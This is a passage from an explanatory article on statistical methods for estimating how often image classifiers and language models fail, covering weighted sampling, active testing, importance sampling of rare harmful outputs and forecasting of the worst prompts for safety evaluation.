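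The rule also applies to repeated answers from a chatbot. A prompt that produces 150 safe answers, the number Broadwater and Broadwater sampled when they looked for hidden failures, could still fail up to 2% of the time. The rule bounds only the rate of failures that the oracle can detect. If a judge model detects 76% of unsafe answers, the upper bound on the true rate after 30,000 unflagged answers rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.3 in 10,000.

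### Correcting the bias with weights

Testers can favour risky inputs and still get an unbiased estimate if they choose inputs at random with known probabilities. Each failure then counts 1/π times, where π is the chance that the sample would include that input. For a pool of N inputs,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × (sum of 1/π over the failures found)

Suppose a score divides a new pool of 10,000 images into 1,000 high-risk and 9,000 low-risk images. The company labels 100 random images from each group and finds 20 failures in the high-risk group and one in the low-risk group. The raw failure rate is 21/200, or 10.5%. But each high-risk image had a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, so those 20 failures represent 200. Each low-risk image had a 1 in 90 chance, so that one failure represents 90. The weighted estimate is therefore 290/10,000, or 2.9%.

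That single low-risk failure accounts for almost a third of the estimate. If the company had happened to find no failures in the low-risk group, the estimate would have been 2.0%, and with two it would have been 3.8%.

The next table compares ways to use 200 labels on this pool, assuming true failure rates of 20% and 1%. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one.

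| Labels | Failures found on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 high-risk | 40 | No estimate for the whole pool |
| 100 high-risk, 100 low-risk | 21 | 0.97 |
| 62 high-risk, 138 low-risk | 14 | 0.90 |
| 200 random images from the whole pool | 6 | 1.17 |

The even split finds more failures than random choice and estimates the failure rate more accurately. The third design, called Neyman allocation, gives the most accurate estimate. It assigns labels in proportion to the size of each group times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate of p. It finds a third fewer failures than the even split because it spends more labels on the large low-risk group. Putting all the labels on high-risk images finds the most failures, but weighting the results can't correct the estimate for images that had no chance of selection.

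DeepEST, an older method for neural networks, combines an adaptive search for mispredictions with this kind of correction. *DeepSample* compared such designs on image classifiers. According to Asgari and colleagues' summary, sampling from groups and sampling with unequal probabilities estimated accuracy well. They conclude from their own experiments on code models that finding failures doesn't systematically make a sampling strategy's estimates less accurate, although some individual strategies had large errors.

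### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues developed a more flexible version, active testing, which sets a separate probability for each input instead of dividing the pool into groups. It uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict where the tested model will go wrong:

1. The surrogate estimates the expected loss for every unlabelled input. If the aim is to measure the failure rate, the loss is 1 for a misprediction and 0 for a correct answer, so the expected loss is the estimated chance of a misprediction.
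2. The tester draws one input at random, with odds proportional to its expected loss, and labels it.
3. The tester can retrain the surrogate with the new label, then repeats the process until the budget runs out.
4. The final estimate is a weighted average of the losses.

The input drawn at step m gets the weight

v = 1 + ((N − M) / (N − m)) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here M is the labelling budget and q is the chance of drawing that input at that step. If every remaining input has the same chance, all weights are 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average. With 10,000 images and 200 labels, an image with ten times the average chance on the first draw gets a weight of 0.12, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.8.

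If each input's chance of selection were proportional to its true loss, a single label would give the exact average loss, but nobody knows the losses in advance. A tester who uses the network as its own surrogate gives confident failures too little chance of selection. In one experiment with a network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, selecting inputs by the network's entropy estimated the loss less accurately than selecting them at random. A random forest, a simpler predictor made of many decision trees, was the best surrogate in that experiment, probably because its mistakes differed from the network's.

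Ensembles of separately trained networks also worked well as surrogates. On photographs in 100 classes, the tested network's entropy underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, and an ensemble avoided most of these errors. Active testing with ensembles needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on clothing images and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on the 100-class photographs. Kossen and colleagues also gave every input a minimum chance of selection, which limits how large a weight can become.

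These savings are for the median squared error over many repeated runs. A median can hide the occasional run in which one heavily weighted failure makes the estimate very inaccurate. Such runs become more likely when failures are rare and the surrogate misses them.

Active testing also can't skip ambiguous inputs such as badly blurred signs. Retraining may not help with them, but the network's mistakes on them still count towards the failure rate.

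### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate afterwards. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the tested model, so a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion. The tested model had to process only the selected inputs, because the surrogate's own uncertainty could determine each input's chance of being selected.

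On text-classification tasks, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random choice, which would need about 47% more labels to match that. One combination, on film reviews, did badly, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to incorrect labels in the dataset. A wrong label can badly distort the estimate when both models confidently give the right answer, because the input then has a low chance of selection and the apparent failure gets a large weight.

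A company normally runs such a test only once, so it also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Models that write out their answers are harder to test this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the same weighting scheme to written answers, and it did not beat random choice on any of four benchmarks. This was partly because entropy over words rises when a model can phrase one answer in several ways. Measuring entropy over meanings did not fix the scheme, because the surrogate was sometimes confident where the tested model was not, and the scheme gave those inputs very large weights.

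They returned to sampling from groups. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It draws a random sample from each group, with slightly more labels for groups whose answers differ more. The estimate is unbiased as long as every group gets at least one label. With 70 labels, its mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random choice, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. The tests included models from the GPT-5.4 series.

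The method is only slightly different from random selection. The number of labels each group gets is proportional to its size times (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p measures how consistent the smaller model's answers are. The square root is never above 0.5, so a question in the least consistent group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as one in the most consistent group. This keeps the weights small and the estimate stable, but the sample won't contain many more failures than a random one. The benchmarks also used questions with checkable answers, so the results don't show how well the method would estimate a rate of harmful answers.

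AcTracer, another 2026 method, samples in several stages. According to Liu and colleagues, it needs a model's internal activations and doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

All these methods estimate an average over many inputs. A chatbot also has a separate probability of failing on each prompt, and this probability can be very small for dangerous prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next word. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

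To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model, sampled answers from that version and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives one once in ten, with each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as in the original. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful answers, each weighted by 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original would need about 10,000 samples to produce one harmful answer on average.

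They made the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's activations. For harmful requests, this vector pointed away from refusal. They kept the two versions similar by mixing their word probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few words. The estimates used 10–20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and matched its results.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It also assumes that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Mixing in the original guarantees this in theory, but a few hundred samples may still miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. The estimate would then usually be too low, with no sign of the problem in the sample.

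The lowest estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests where none of the samples was harmful. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples only puts the probability below about 3 in 10,000, so it can't confirm an estimate of one in a million.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They changed the model's weights to make the event more likely, while limiting how far the new model moved from the original. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included, when the event was the presence of a particular token (a word or part of a word) and had a probability between one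 in 10 million and one in a billion. Estimates for the rarest events on the small model GPT-2, from 128 samples each, were still rough, and the margin needed to cover 95% of the estimates averaged about a factor of 16 across events. The events weren't safety failures, and the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

### Methods from physics

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics to a small model that writes children's stories. Physicists use the method to study events that a simulation almost never reaches by chance, such as rare changes in a molecule. The adapted method starts with a finished story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that favours stories with more extreme scores. After many steps, with the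 preference for extreme scores set at several strengths, a statistical correction recovers how common each score is in the original model.

Dorman and colleagues scored the stories by how hard they were to read. When each approach generated about 400 million words or word parts, their method reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did. Many of the least readable stories it found repeated a syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability.

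The method works without the model's weights, but it needs a score that changes gradually. A judge that only marks answers as safe or harmful can't be used to measure whether the search is getting closer to a harmful answer. There may be other obstacles, because when Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from physical simulations. Its method works like the sample of high-risk and low-risk images, but it groups unfinished answers. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers to a prompt, each with a weight of 0.01, and its activations suggest that five may become harmful. The method copies some of those five and drops some of the other 95 until each group has 50. Each answer in the possibly harmful group now weighs 0.001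 and each of the others 0.019, so each group's total weight is unchanged. The model then continues all 100 answers, and the process repeats.

The estimate is unbiased even if the activations are poor at identifying promising answers, because the original model generates every word. Poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. Testers can also reuse the answers if they change their definition of harm, whereas an unsafe version of the model built for one kind of harm may miss another.

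An estimate of zero from any of these methods may mean only that the search failed. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied how often random inputs lead small models to choose a particular next word. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned zero, while a method based on activations tended to overestimate. The best method depended on which error mattered more, and the activation-based one could score best when the penalty for underestimating was high.

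### From a few prompts to millions

Even an accurate failure probability for one prompt may not apply to the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewrite of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

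In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a set far larger than the developer can test. They measured the probability p of a harmful output for each test prompt and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

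For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast is about 5% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

In tests on Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off.

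The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for ordinary users whose requests change slowly, but less so for attackers, who change their prompts when they find something that works. The test set must also be large enough for its ten worst prompts to reflect the pattern among much rarer prompts.

### Using one sample for both purposes

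A tester who only wants to find failures should label the highest-ranked inputs first, while one who only needs a bound on the failure rate should label random inputs. A weighted sample can do both if every input has a known chance of selection and failures are common enough to appear in the low-risk group. The sample of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk images meets these conditions. For a single prompt, importance sampling can similarly produce both examples of harmful answers and an estimate of how likely they are.

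The combined design works less well for a rare failure that the score ranks low. Suppose the company uses the even split and finds no misread stop signs in either group. If all such signs are in the low-risk group, only the 100 labels there help to limit the estimate of how many exist. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% for that group, or about 270 misread stop signs. With 200 images drawn at random from the whole pool, the limit would have been 150. Moving more labels to the high-risk group would probably reveal more failures, but it would also raise the limit above 270.
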